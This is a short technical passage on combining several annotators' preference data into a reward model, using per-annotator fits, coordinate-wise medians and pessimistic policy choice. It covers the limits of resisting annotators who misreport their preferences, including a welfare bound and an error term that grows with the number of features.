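1. Fit a separate reward to each annotator's comparisons, with a confidence region around it.
2. Take the median of each weight across annotators, for every combination of rewards in those regions.
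3. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the worst of these medians.

The gain from lying then shrinks as each annotator answers more questions, provided that policies can vary each feature independently. But every annotator's data must cover all the policies the system might choose, whereas ordinary pessimistic methods need data covering only the best one. Eliminating that gain entirely would have a much larger drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if no annotator can ever gain by lying, the method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of annotators, or 10% with ten annotators.

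Taking the median of each weight separately can also produce a reward that nobody holds. If one person cares only about accuracy, another only about clarity and a third only about brevity, the median of every weight is zero, and the policy has nothing to optimise. The guarantee's error bound includes a term for this, proportional to √(d/k), where d is the number of features and k is the number of annotators. That term is small only when there are many more annotators than features, so a reward model with thousands of features would need many thousands of annotators.
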